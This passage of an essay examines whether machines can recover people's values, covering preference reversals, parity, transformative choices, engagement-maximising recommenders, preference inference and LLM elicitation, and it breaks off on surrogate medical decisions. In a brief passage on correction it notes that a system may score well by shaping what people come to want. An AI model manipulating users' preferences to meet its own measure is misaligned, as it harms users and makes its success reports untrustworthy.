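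This is a problem for anyone who infers preferences from behaviour. A company that learned from the prices people set would recommend the long shot, while one that learned from their choices would often recommend the safe bet, and each could predict its own kind of data well. Slovic warns against assuming that the choices show what people really want and the prices are mistakes. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but the traders may have discovered what they had wanted all along or just learned to stop losing money.

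The experiments don't show that people have no preferences at all. People preferred winning $16 to losing $2 however the question was asked. But the bets in each pair had similar average values and different attractions, so a small shift in attention could change the answer.

### When neither option is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices would stay open even if a person weighed every consideration properly. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) imagines someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and has to say which tastes better to them right now. The small-improvement argument then goes as follows.

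1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse to them than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better to them than the plain pie.
3. The pie with whipped cream doesn't taste better to them than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, anything tastier than the pie would also be tastier than the sorbet. Steps 2 and 3 rule this out, so they aren't equally tasty.
5. So the pie is not better than the sorbet, worse than it or equal to it.

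Chang concludes that the two desserts are on a par, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Options on a par are similar in overall value but very different in kind. Careers in law and philosophy could be on a par for someone who wants both financial security and intellectual excitement. A corner office at the law firm would improve the legal career, but it wouldn't settle the choice.

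A recommender that gives each option a single score can't represent parity, because either one score is higher or the two are equal, and the smallest improvement breaks a tie. The system could use a range of weights instead. Suppose law scores 9 for security and 5 for excitement, philosophy scores 5 and 9, and the person's values support giving security anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent of the weight. As security's weight rises, law's total goes from 6.2 to 7.8 and philosophy's from 7.8 to 6.2. Raising law's security score to 9.5 raises its total at every weight, but philosophy still wins at some of them. The system could report that neither career scores higher across the whole range, but it would have no grounds for picking one.

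Chang thinks the person can go further by committing to something one of the options offers, such as the security of a legal career. This act of will creates a new reason, so the person may now have most reason to become a lawyer. Someone else in the same position could commit to intellectual excitement and have most reason to become a philosopher. People can also drift, for instance by studying law to please their parents. Chang considers this rational too, since it doesn't go against any reason they already had.

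If Chang is right, an AI might be able to predict that a student will commit to law, but the prediction wouldn't give the student a reason to choose law, as the commitment would. Her view is controversial because many philosophers doubt that people can create reasons by an act of will, but the small-improvement argument doesn't depend on it.

### Ignorance, vagueness and incomparability

Other philosophers explain hard choices without parity. Their explanations differ on what further information could achieve.

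| Explanation | What is true of the pie and the sorbet | What more information could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the person can't tell | Show which is better, or that they are equal |
| Vagueness | There is no definite answer, as with whether a man with thinning hair is bald | Show that the case is borderline |
| Incomparability | No comparison between them holds | Show that they can't be compared |
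| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal | Show that they are on a par |

An example with two suitcases shows why ignorance is a serious possibility. Suppose a traveller lifts both and can't tell which is heavier. Putting a paperback in one makes it heavier than before, but the traveller still can't tell which of the two is heavier. These judgements follow the same pattern as the taster's, even though one suitcase must be heavier or they must weigh the same.

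Chang replies that taste is different because people have authority, within a margin of error, over what tastes better to them. If the whipped cream is too small an improvement to exceed that margin, one can add more. This is convincing for desserts but less so for careers, about which people don't know a great deal of what matters. Chang argues that they can still be certain enough, for practical purposes, that neither career is better and that the two aren't equal. That may be true of some people, but it is hard to know which ones.

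Chang argues that vagueness does not explain hard choices, because if there were no definite answer, it would be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard. A defender of vagueness might respond that a choice can feel hard simply because so much depends on it.

Incomparability is harder to rule out, since step 5 would also hold if the two options couldn't be compared. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, therefore needs a separate argument that at least some such options are comparable. The usual example, which *Parity of Value* (2007) introduces, compares the creativity of Mozart, Michelangelo and a terrible composer called Talentlessi. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. A long line of composers, each slightly better than the last, could run from Talentlessi up to Mozart. If one small improvement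 can never make a comparable pair incomparable, Michelangelo must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Mozart.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain is left. *Parity and Comparability* raises a different concern, that Chang's case for comparability may assume what it needs to prove.

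For a recommender, it matters most whether ignorance is the right explanation. If it is, one career may be better for the student, and better data might reveal which. On the other three explanations, there is no better career for the system to miss. This weakens the argument that hidden values lead to poor recommendations, because a hidden value makes a recommendation poor only if it makes another option better. If law and philosophy are on a par for a student, a system that recommends law hasn't sent the student to the worse career. It may still do harm if the student drifts into law on its suggestion without considering which career to commit to.

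### Choosing an experience one can't imagine

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people often face major choices without knowing what the options are like. Her main example is becoming a parent. Before having a child, a person can't know what it will be like for them, and the experience may also change what they care about most. Paul calls a choice transformative when it has both features.

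Paul argues that people can't calculate the expected value of parenthood when they want to decide by what it will be like, because they can't assign a value to an experience they can't imagine. As Reuter and Messerli (2018) explain in *Transformative Decisions*, Paul doesn't think that finding out how satisfied other parents are solves this problem, because results for large groups are too coarse to tell you how you will respond.

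This objection is partly the reference class problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example based on the philosopher Sarah Moss's work. Suppose half of all people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline one can't simply rely on the overall figure. More detailed data would help in this case.

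Another of Paul's objections would apply even if the data were perfect. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that someone who looks because everyone has a good experience isn't choosing based on what the experience is like, and that in important personal decisions people should assign the values themselves. The mystery box seems to show that testimony can justify a choice, so Paul's reply depends on whether people have good reason to want their own assessment as well.

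Paul's argument also assumes that what parenthood will feel like is central to the decision. To test this assumption, Reuter and Messerli first worked out when an unknown feeling could change a decision. In their example, Mary gives 40 per cent of the weight to whether her partner wants a child, 35 per cent to money and 25 per cent to what parenthood will feel like. Her partner is strongly in favour and the money is neutral, so having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the feeling counted entirely against having a child, not having one would score only 0.425, so Mary can decide without knowing how parenthood feels. An unknown feeling is certain to leave the decision open only if it carries at least half the weight.

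Reuter and Messerli then asked 53 people without children to rate the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10. On average, imagining what parenthood would feel like received 17 per cent of the weight, compared with 20 per cent for discussing it with a partner and 19 per cent for costs.

However, the method made a result near 17 per cent likely, because someone who rates all six considerations equally gives each 16.7 per cent. For the feeling to reach 50 per cent, a person who rated it 10 would have to give the other five an average of 2 or less. The participants also weren't necessarily deciding whether to have a child. The calculation uses weights from before the decision, although becoming a parent may change them. The study is good evidence that people consider more than feelings, but it doesn't show that what they know beforehand is usually enough.

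### The dentist and the pianist

Bloom and Paul imagine an AI concierge advising a behavioural economist who has an offer from a more prestigious university but would have to move further from her ageing parents to accept it. The AI would choose for her and, for a small extra fee, turn down the other job. It could avoid the problem of experiences that people can't imagine beforehand, because it has data on similar people who have already taken each job.

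They illustrate what the AI might miss with a starker choice between becoming a dentist and becoming a pianist. The future dentist would report a happiness of +4 and enjoy being wealthy and comfortable. The future pianist would report only +2 but find a life devoted to music much more satisfying. Each would be glad not to have chosen the other path. The table below adds invented figures to theirs to show how the dentist, the pianist and the person choosing might judge both lives.

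| Who is judging | Life as a dentist | Life as a pianist |
|---|---|---|
| The future dentist | +4 | 0 |
| The future pianist | −1 | +2 |
| The person choosing now | +1 | +3 |

Satisfaction surveys give the AI only the dentists' +4 and the pianists' +2, because people report on the career they have. It therefore recommends dentistry, and someone who follows that advice will probably be pleased. But the person choosing in this table cares more about music, and dentistry would satisfy them by replacing that concern with others. Their later satisfaction can't show that dentistry was the right choice, because they would have been satisfied as a pianist too.

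Paul therefore thinks the process of choosing matters. An authentic choice, in her sense, requires people to imagine each life accurately and judge it for themselves, not just keep the final say. If the economist asks for the AI's figures, does the calculation herself and takes the higher-scoring job, Paul would call her choice autonomous but not authentic.

Bloom thinks that trusted data and a free final choice are enough. He accepts that choosing changes how people judge the result, but this is also true of trivial decisions. People who pick one of two identical biscuits tend to like the one they picked more afterwards, yet choosing a biscuit doesn't require deep imaginative understanding. Data can also cover more than happiness. Some studies suggest that parents have less pleasure than non-parents but find their lives more meaningful, and a person can use both findings without first imagining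 parenthood.

Bloom is right that an AI could report on meaning as well as pleasure. But if becoming a dentist changes how much someone cares about meaning, a more detailed survey won't show whether to weigh meaning and pleasure by their current standards or their later ones. Choosing a biscuit hardly raises this problem, because it leaves almost everything a person cares about unchanged.

Paul argues that people can't accurately imagine a transformed life, so they can't meet her standard of authenticity by imagining the outcome. She suggests they instead ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. This makes some sense when the alternative is to carry on as before, but it doesn't help someone choose between dentistry and music, because they would discover something either way.

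Bloom and Paul agree that whether people want authenticity is an empirical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Oktar and Lombrozo in which people considered choosing between a partner who was a better match on paper and one who felt right. Most favoured the one who felt right, and they tended to prefer intuition when they thought authenticity was at stake. But the cases were imaginary, and people can follow a gut feeling without accurately imagining a life with each partner.

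### Giving weight to past and future selves

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew's 2019 account of transformative choices treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group. Each self has its own values, and a rational choice maximises a weighted combination of those values. Data on other people help to predict what the future selves will value.

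Ignoring past selves for simplicity, suppose the person choosing between dentistry and music gives a share w of the weight to their present self and the rest to the future self that each choice would produce. Using the figures in the table,

dentist = 1w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 3w

pianist = 3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + w

Dentistry scores higher if w, the present self's share of the weight, is less than half, and music scores higher if it is more. The formula makes the disagreement precise, but data about dentists and pianists can't determine what w should be. An AI that relies only on later satisfaction in effect sets w to zero.

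Paul raised two objections to Pettigrew's method in 2022. One is that it treats future selves like other people, whereas the person choosing wants to know how to continue their own life. The other is that the scores different selves give their lives may not be comparable. If pianists are harsher judges, a pianist's +2 could represent as good a life as a dentist's +4. Pettigrew suggests a way to match the scales, but philosophers still disagree about whether any such method works.

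### How much experience matters

In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen accepts that people often can't predict what a new life will feel like, but thinks this matters less than Paul supposes because achievement, friendship and meaning are good for people apart from how they feel. The painter Gauguin couldn't have known what it would be like to leave his family for Tahiti, but he could know that becoming a great artist would be better for him than remaining a mediocre one. Kauppinen recommends choosing by how each option would fit into one's life story, including whether it would build on past efforts and commitments.

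He also argues that people's feelings are often less at risk than they think. Research on emotional predictions has found that people overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them, and that they usually return close to their ordinary mood. There are exceptions, such as living with an abusive spouse, but people can know that this would be bad without having experienced it.

Kauppinen rejects Paul's idea of choosing a new life in order to discover what it is like. In his example, learning what it is like to be a parent adds 10 points, and never learning what it is like to grow old without children subtracts 5. Finding out is therefore worth a net 5 points, but the experience of being a parent could be worth anything from −100 to +100. It would be irrational to take that risk for 5 points.

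Kauppinen's approach gives a recommender useful things to measure, such as whether people in a career finish work they are proud of or keep their friends. It helps less with the choice between becoming a dentist and becoming a pianist, because either life could include great achievements and form a coherent story, and the person choosing may not yet know which achievements they would care about more. Kauppinen can say that some achievements are objectively better for people whatever they come to want, but a system that relied on this would need a theory of the good life as well as data about the person.

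### What advice can still do

An adviser can help even when the chooser's values are partly unsettled. A student deciding between dentistry and music can learn what each job pays, how many trained pianists earn a living and how much time they spend teaching. An AI could also report how people changed after making the choice. If most amateur pianists who became dentists stopped playing within five years and didn't miss it, the student can consider now whether to become someone like that. A single predicted satisfaction score would leave this out.

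Satisfaction data are more useful for ruling out bad options than for choosing among good ones. Suppose 90 per cent of dentists and 88 per cent of pianists are glad they chose their careers. The difference means little, since people tend to approve of what they have chosen. But if only 30 per cent of people in a third career are glad they chose it despite this tendency, that is strong evidence against that career.

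An adviser can also suggest smaller steps. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended making big decisions less abrupt and easier to reverse, for example by living with someone before marrying them. The student could spend a summer assisting a dentist or playing in a band. A trial isn't neutral, because either summer may begin to change what the student wants. Some choices, such as having a child, can't be tried out at all.

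The adviser may affect which values people form. Suppose a careers service recommends dentistry to thousands of undecided students. Many follow the advice, come to value what dentistry offers and say years later that the service knew them well. To check whether it did, the service could take students who seem suited to both dentistry and music, and randomly recommend dentistry to half of them and music to the other half. If both groups ended up equally pleased with their paths, their satisfaction would be no evidence that the service had known which career suited each student.

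## Whether a machine can recover a person's values

People have settled views about many things, even if some of their values form only when they make a choice. A machine can try to infer these values from what someone does or says, and can revise its conclusions when the person objects. Each method relies on assumptions about people, and recommendations can go wrong when those assumptions are false.

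### Why clicks can mislead

A considered preference is what someone would want on informed reflection. It may differ from their revealed preference, what their behaviour suggests they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed more.

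Their model splits a person who watches videos online into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, the reflective self still wants to continue with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Each of these is worth v to it, and any later ones are worth nothing. Every video also costs W, the value of what the person could have done instead. The impulsive self starts another video with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants, which adds p/(1 − p) unwanted videos on average. Therefore

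expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that the reflective self wants ten videos and gains 1 from each.

| Chance that the impulsive self starts another video (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

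In the last row, the person would watch 29 videos and end up 9 points worse off, so the reflective self stays away. A company that recorded only viewing time would see the number of videos watched rise steadily until the person suddenly quit. It also couldn't tell why that number had risen from 10 to 14. If the videos had become more interesting, so that the reflective self wanted to watch 14 of them, the benefit would be 14 instead of 6.

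Tempting videos may also be better ones, so removing everything that appeals to the impulsive self wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. The benefit is then highest, at 14.7, when p is about 0.68 and the person watches about 12 videos. A company that maximised viewing would raise p to about 0.95, and the person would then watch more than 29 videos and gain almost nothing.

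The company in this model wants its users to be happy, and its only mistake is to treat viewing as a measure of happiness. The model doesn't show how often real companies make this mistake. Morewedge (2024), in *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*, summarises some evidence and an argument he made with colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Facebook users whom researchers paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks spent more time with their families and said they felt better. Many stayed away after the payments stopped, which suggests they had been using Facebook out of habit.

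Morewedge argues that algorithms trained on behaviour also learn people's biases. Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on past decisions, and it learned to prefer men, a bias that nobody had noticed before. Netflix users put documentaries such as *Planet Earth* on their watch lists but binge on *Bridgerton*, so an algorithm trained on what they watch will recommend more soaps.

The Netflix example is less clear than the Facebook one. Someone may add a documentary to their list because they feel they ought to watch it, and a soap may be what they need after a long day. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, and viewing data can't confirm this.

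One remedy is to measure behaviour for longer. When Facebook's owner, Meta, sent users fewer notifications, visits fell at first but later recovered and grew. Morewedge also suggests training algorithms on people who choose more carefully or are happier with the results. That could reduce the influence of impulsive choices, but it could also give a user recommendations that suit those people and not the user.

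Behaviour seems to carry some information about values. *On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026), a master's thesis, estimated readers' values by counting words in their reviews on Goodreads, a book website, and did the same for the descriptions of books recommended to them. Standard recommenders matched readers' values weakly but positively. Giving the recommenders the readers' value profiles improved the match, which isn't very surprising, since the same kind of profile was used to judge the results. Counting words might also give a reader who complains that a novel is obsessed with power a high score for valuing power.

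### The same choice with opposite goals

A more ambitious approach is to work out someone's goals and mistakes together, then recommend what they would choose without the mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that we can't tell from behaviour alone which parts of it are mistakes.

They describe a person by a goal, R, and a way of choosing, p, which turns the goal into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose Bloom always picks restaurant B over the cheese-filled restaurant A. Here are three explanations.

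| What he wants | How he chooses | What he picks | What a helpful guide should recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid cheese | Picks what he wants most | B | B |
| To eat cheese | Picks what he wants least | B | A |
| Nothing in particular | Always picks B | B | Either |

The same method works for any behaviour and any goal, because one can always suppose a way of choosing that turns that goal into that behaviour. Watching Bloom for longer doesn't help, because all three kinds of explanation could still fit even if the guide knew what he would do in every possible situation. They would also predict his next choice equally well, so the problem affects a guide that tries to improve on his choices but not a system that only predicts them.

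Scientists often resolve this ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose a program that just reproduces Bloom's choices takes 1,000 lines. The explanation that he wants nothing and simply makes those choices needs hardly any more. The true explanation must also separate his tastes from his haste, habits and misunderstandings of menus, so it might take 1,200 lines. Reversing both the goal and the way of choosing produces the opposite explanation and adds perhaps two lines. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore favours the one in which Bloom wants nothing, and barely separates the true explanation from its opposite.

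The proof covers the empty explanation and the reversed one, provided that the programming language is reasonable. The claim that the true explanation is much longer is plausible but unproven. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of someone's mistakes would have to include many details like this.

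The opposite explanation isn't always absurd. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and can call Bob's bet or fold. Calling would fit two explanations. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing, having judged from his confident play that his hand is better. Seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help an observer tell which explanation is right, but only if the observer already assumes that she chooses sensibly.

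### What a few assumptions can add

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they make. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will let a machine infer the rest.

With a simple assumption about how people choose, the guide can infer a lot from Bloom's record. Suppose people pick the option they prefer 80 per cent of the time and choose by mistake the other 20 per cent, and that Bloom picks the restaurant without cheese on nine evenings out of ten. If the guide started with even odds, the odds that he prefers to avoid cheese are now 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1. But if the guide gave equal probability to the opposite assumption, that people pick what they want *least* 80 per cent of the time, the odds would still be even. Hardly anyone would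 take that possibility seriously, but the reason for rejecting it doesn't come from Bloom's record.

The 80 per cent assumption is safe for cheese but not for videos. If someone starts another video on nine evenings out of ten, the same calculation gives odds of 65,536 to 1 that they want to, even if they are acting on impulse. A machine therefore needs a model of what kinds of mistake people make, as well as how many.

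Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, a view called resource rationality. Someone who picks the first decent restaurant on a list may be saving effort, so the choice is weak evidence of how much they would like the restaurants further down. The approach gives more weight to choices made after longer thought. If the video watcher deletes the app after thinking about it all weekend, that could count for more than many late nights of viewing.

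This may well rule out the absurd explanations, but it won't correct every mistake. Thinking for longer doesn't always lead to better choices. Students who analysed their reasons for liking a poster were later less pleased with the one they took home. Armstrong and Mindermann also thought explaining most human biases this way would be extremely difficult in practice. And an assumption that fits most people's mistakes can be wrong for someone whose mistakes are unusual. Under the usual assumptions, a person who compulsively orders food that makes them ill appears to love it.

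So premise 4 of the opening argument is right that we can't infer what anyone values from behaviour alone, but we can infer a great deal if we add assumptions that almost everybody accepts.

### How a machine can choose its next question

Bloom could also tell the guide that he hates cheese. Talking is behaviour too, so the guide still has to assume that he means what he says, but this is usually a safe assumption.

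A good question rules out many possibilities whatever the answer is. Suppose the guide has eight equally likely theories about what a diner wants. If four of them predict "yes" to a question and four predict "no", either answer leaves four theories. If only one predicts "yes", a "yes" leaves one theory, but seven times out of eight the answer will be "no" and leave seven, for an average of 6.25.

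In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to ask informative, easy-to-answer questions based on the conversation so far, rather than having a program calculate what to ask. Such questions can clear up ambiguities that people don't notice in their own descriptions. For example, someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may want match reports or help with their serve.

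The 388 participants spent five minutes conveying which articles they would like to read, when they think it is acceptable to steal bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some answered GPT-4's questions, some wrote a description of what they wanted, and some of those asked about articles rated examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. Its predictions were better with its own questions than with people's descriptions in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than descriptions in all three subjects, although the study was too small to be sure of this for stealing bread. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing a description.

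Six out of ten is a modest success, and each method had only 20 to 30 participants per subject. For email addresses, predictions based on people's own descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One person wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu", an exception they hadn't thought of until they saw an example.

More recent systems choose questions more systematically. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes two of them. STaR-GATE trains a language model to ask for information when a request is unclear. PEBOL combines a language model with methods that balance questions about options that already look good against questions about options it has little information about. *CA-BED* (2026) presents a method that plans several questions ahead by estimating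 how likely each answer is. For example, "Is tonight a special occasion?" may rule out few restaurants, but the answer can help a guide decide whether to ask about noise or price next.

These methods can only choose between possibilities that the system has considered. If none of the guide's eight theories involves cheese, the guide could rule out seven of them with excellent questions and still send Bloom to restaurant A. When a person has no settled preference, the question may also influence the answer. Li and colleagues found no sign that talking to GPT-4 had shifted people's judgements overall, but they compared groups, so opposite shifts in different people could have cancelled out.

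### Asking what people pay attention to

We can know which articles someone prefers without knowing why they want to read them. Klingefjord and colleagues tried to discover people's values directly, by asking what they pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, who were representative in age, sex and politics. Each person chose a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking an AI whether to have an abortion, and discussed what the AI should consider in its reply.

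People often began with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot could then ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when the person had lived by that value, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card" that the person could edit, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. One participant wanted the AI to help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

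The cards can separate values that share a name. Honesty may mean admitting how weak the evidence is to one person, choosing words that nobody will misunderstand to another, and saying what they feel even when it seems risky to a third. The word "honesty" alone wouldn't give an assistant enough information to decide how to talk to any of them.

Ninety-seven per cent of participants received a card describing their values, and 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, which typically took 15 minutes. This is good evidence that people can describe their values in more detail than a slogan does. But recognising oneself in a description doesn't prove that it is accurate. People may accept a card because GPT-4 writes fluently, or because it lists values that few would reject, such as wisdom and honesty.

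Another result makes this worry more serious. Klingefjord and colleagues showed people cards written about their chosen request alongside cards about other requests, and asked which would be wise to use. People selected 38.2 per cent of the cards about their chosen request and 38.3 per cent of the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are appealing enough to seem wise almost anywhere.

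A stricter test would measure whether a person's card helps predict their later choices better than a stranger's card does. It would also have to cover choices in their own life, because participants in this experiment said how an AI should treat someone else. A person who thinks an AI should encourage others to decide for themselves might still want firm advice about their own career.

### Letting people correct mistakes

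A system doesn't have to get someone's values right at the first attempt if the person can correct it. Suppose a guide suggests a restaurant "because you like quiet places", and the diner replies that she chose her earlier restaurants only because they were close to home. Her past choices fit both explanations, and her reply shows which is right. If the guide had given no reason, she could only have rejected the restaurant, and the guide might have concluded that she disliked the food.

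This works only if the correction changes later recommendations. Stray and colleagues cite research showing that placebo controls, which do nothing, can make users more satisfied. Users may also not notice even large effects of controls that do work. A company therefore can't find out whether its controls help by asking users if they feel in control. It could instead apply only some of a user's corrections and check whether the later recommendations suit the user better.

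People also can't correct mistakes they don't see. If a guide never shows someone a jazz club, they can't complain that it has underestimated their love of jazz. The guide should therefore sometimes suggest things outside their usual range. The two friends might never have told the booking site about the conversation they missed, but they could have mentioned it if the site had asked the next day whether the evening had gone as they hoped.

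A system also should not always treat a user's latest request as a correction. Stray and colleagues ask whether a service should show dieting videos to someone who wants them but seems to have an eating disorder. Following the request could harm that person. But a service that overrides requests whenever it predicts they will be harmful could also override requests from people who are merely unusual.

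Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a machine free to influence people may do better by its own measure by changing what they do. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a related objection to judging systems only by whether they satisfy expressed preferences, because a system could score well by shaping what people come to want. So if someone corrects a guide less often, it may have learned their tastes, their tastes may have shifted to match its recommendations, or they may have given up complaining.

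### Bringing a person's records together

Recovering a person's values is difficult partly because each company sees only part of their life. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that users should combine their own records and have an AI agent use them. Companies have little reason to share data with competitors, and European law restricts how the largest ones can combine it. But the same law gives people the right to download much of their own data.

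In a small test, 15 people exported their records from services including Amazon, Google and Twitter/X. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models recommended YouTube videos to them, using either their YouTube history alone or that history plus the other records. Participants judged the videos without knowing which records the agent had used. With the other records added, the share of videos they wanted to watch rose only from 61.5 to 64.6 per cent for videos meant to match interests already visible on YouTube, but from 45.3 to 58.3 per cent for videos meant to reveal new interests.

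The larger gain is about 20 more videos out of roughly 150, from only 15 people. The baseline was also an agent that saw only one person's YouTube history, not YouTube's own recommender, which can learn from millions of other users. The comparison therefore shows that the extra records helped the agent, but not that people would get better recommendations by leaving YouTube's system. Wang and colleagues see the two kinds of information as complementary.

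Joining records doesn't reveal a person's reasons, either. Someone who suddenly searches for recipes may have started a diet or be planning a partner's birthday. The user can tell the agent which it is, but the agent can't learn this from an Amazon order. Exporting the data also takes effort, and sending it all to one AI company would give that company a fuller picture of the user than any of the original services had. Wang and colleagues expect models that run on people's own devices to solve much of this problem.

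### Are preferences the wrong thing to learn?

Most of these methods are designed to find out which options a person prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for a general assistant. Their argument about reasons is roughly as follows.

1. A preference only says that one option ranks above another.
2. People form preferences from reasons, using concepts such as beauty, humour and health.
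3. To extend someone's preferences to new options in a way they would endorse, one usually has to know those reasons.
4. So a system that learns only preferences is likely to go wrong in new situations.

The vegan-cheese restaurant is a new option of this kind for the two diners who avoid cheese. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that current training methods treat all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing preference. Smart and colleagues also criticise these methods for treating preferences as fixed.

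An obvious reply is that any usable account of values must still rank options. The friends who want to talk can go to only one restaurant tonight, and a description of their friendship doesn't determine which one. Defenders of preferences can add that a complete set of preferences would include how each of the two diners ranks the vegan-cheese restaurant, and so would capture the difference between them.

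Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept most of this. In their model, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, combines the results where possible, and then acts. Combining the results still produces a ranking, although it can have gaps in hard choices like the ones Chang describes. Klingefjord and colleagues likewise cite theories that derive preferences from values.

The main disagreement is about what a system should learn and store. A complete list of a person's preferences would be impossibly long. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of restaurant and 523,776 pairs to compare, and adding a feature such as vegan cheese doubles the number of kinds. A short reason such as "she objects to dairy farming" settles a large share of those comparisons, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

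However, people can be wrong about their own reasons, as the shoppers and the students who read about the messy crib may have been. An assistant should therefore check a stated reason against what the person does. If someone says they object to dairy farming but orders ice cream every week, it makes sense to ask about this before recommending the vegan restaurant.

How much the distinction matters depends on the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score for each option can be good enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They propose that an assistant that helps with all parts of someone's life should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, much as doctors are expected to follow professional standards as well as patients' wishes. But a good assistant would still need to know a lot about the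 person, so the problem of finding out what they value remains.

Some critics and defenders of this research now work together. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would represent more than a ranking. Like values cards, these models will need to be tested on whether they help with new choices by particular people.

### Knowing enough for one decision

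A complete description of someone's values may be impossible, but a recommendation rarely needs one. Suppose a guide is choosing a restaurant for the two friends and scores each restaurant on quietness and on food.

| Restaurant | Quietness | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 9 | 5 |
| Market | 4 | 7 |
| Harbour | 7 | 8 |

If quietness has weight w and food has weight 1 − w, Garden scores 5 + 4w and Market scores 7 − 3w, so Garden scores higher whenever w is above about 0.29. If the friends say quietness matters at least as much as food, w is at least 0.5, and the guide can rank Garden above Market without knowing w exactly.

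Harbour makes the choice harder because it scores 8 − w, so Garden beats it only if w is above 0.6. The guide now has a reason to ask another question, such as whether the friends would accept a little more noise for much better food. If they would, it should recommend Harbour, and it can do so without knowing the exact weight.

This greatly weakens the objection that values are impossible to specify. Nobody has to write down everything the friends care about, or even everything they care about in restaurants. The guide only needs to know enough to tell which of three places would suit them best tonight, and most of the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect that choice.

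However, the calculation can't reveal a consideration that is missing from the table. If one friend has just quarrelled with the owner of Harbour, questions about noise and food won't bring this up, and the guide's confidence will be misplaced. An open question might bring it up, and so might showing the friends the restaurant's name before booking. That is probably enough for dinner, since they can object or go somewhere else next time. A choice of career deserves many more questions, because someone may spend years in the wrong one before discovering what the adviser left out.

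## Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Unlike a diner, a patient in a coma can't complain about a bad recommendation and so help improve later ones. If her doctors are wrong about whether she wanted them to restart her heart, she may die without anyone discovering the mistake. Decisions on a patient's behalf are common. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) report that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when important choices have to be made.

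A patient's own instructions, such as a written advance directive, come first. If there are none that apply, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough about the patient's values, the surrogate chooses what would be best for the patient, judged by what a reasonable person would want. Surrogates often have to use substituted judgment, because many people never write a directive and many directives are too vague to settle the decision at hand.

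### How often families are right

In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies that had asked patients and their surrogates about the same hypothetical medical situations. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the surrogates were wrong about what the patient wanted roughly 32 per cent of the time, and that they often assumed the patient wanted what they would want themselves. Other research found that discussing the subject beforehand did little to improve surrogates' accuracy.

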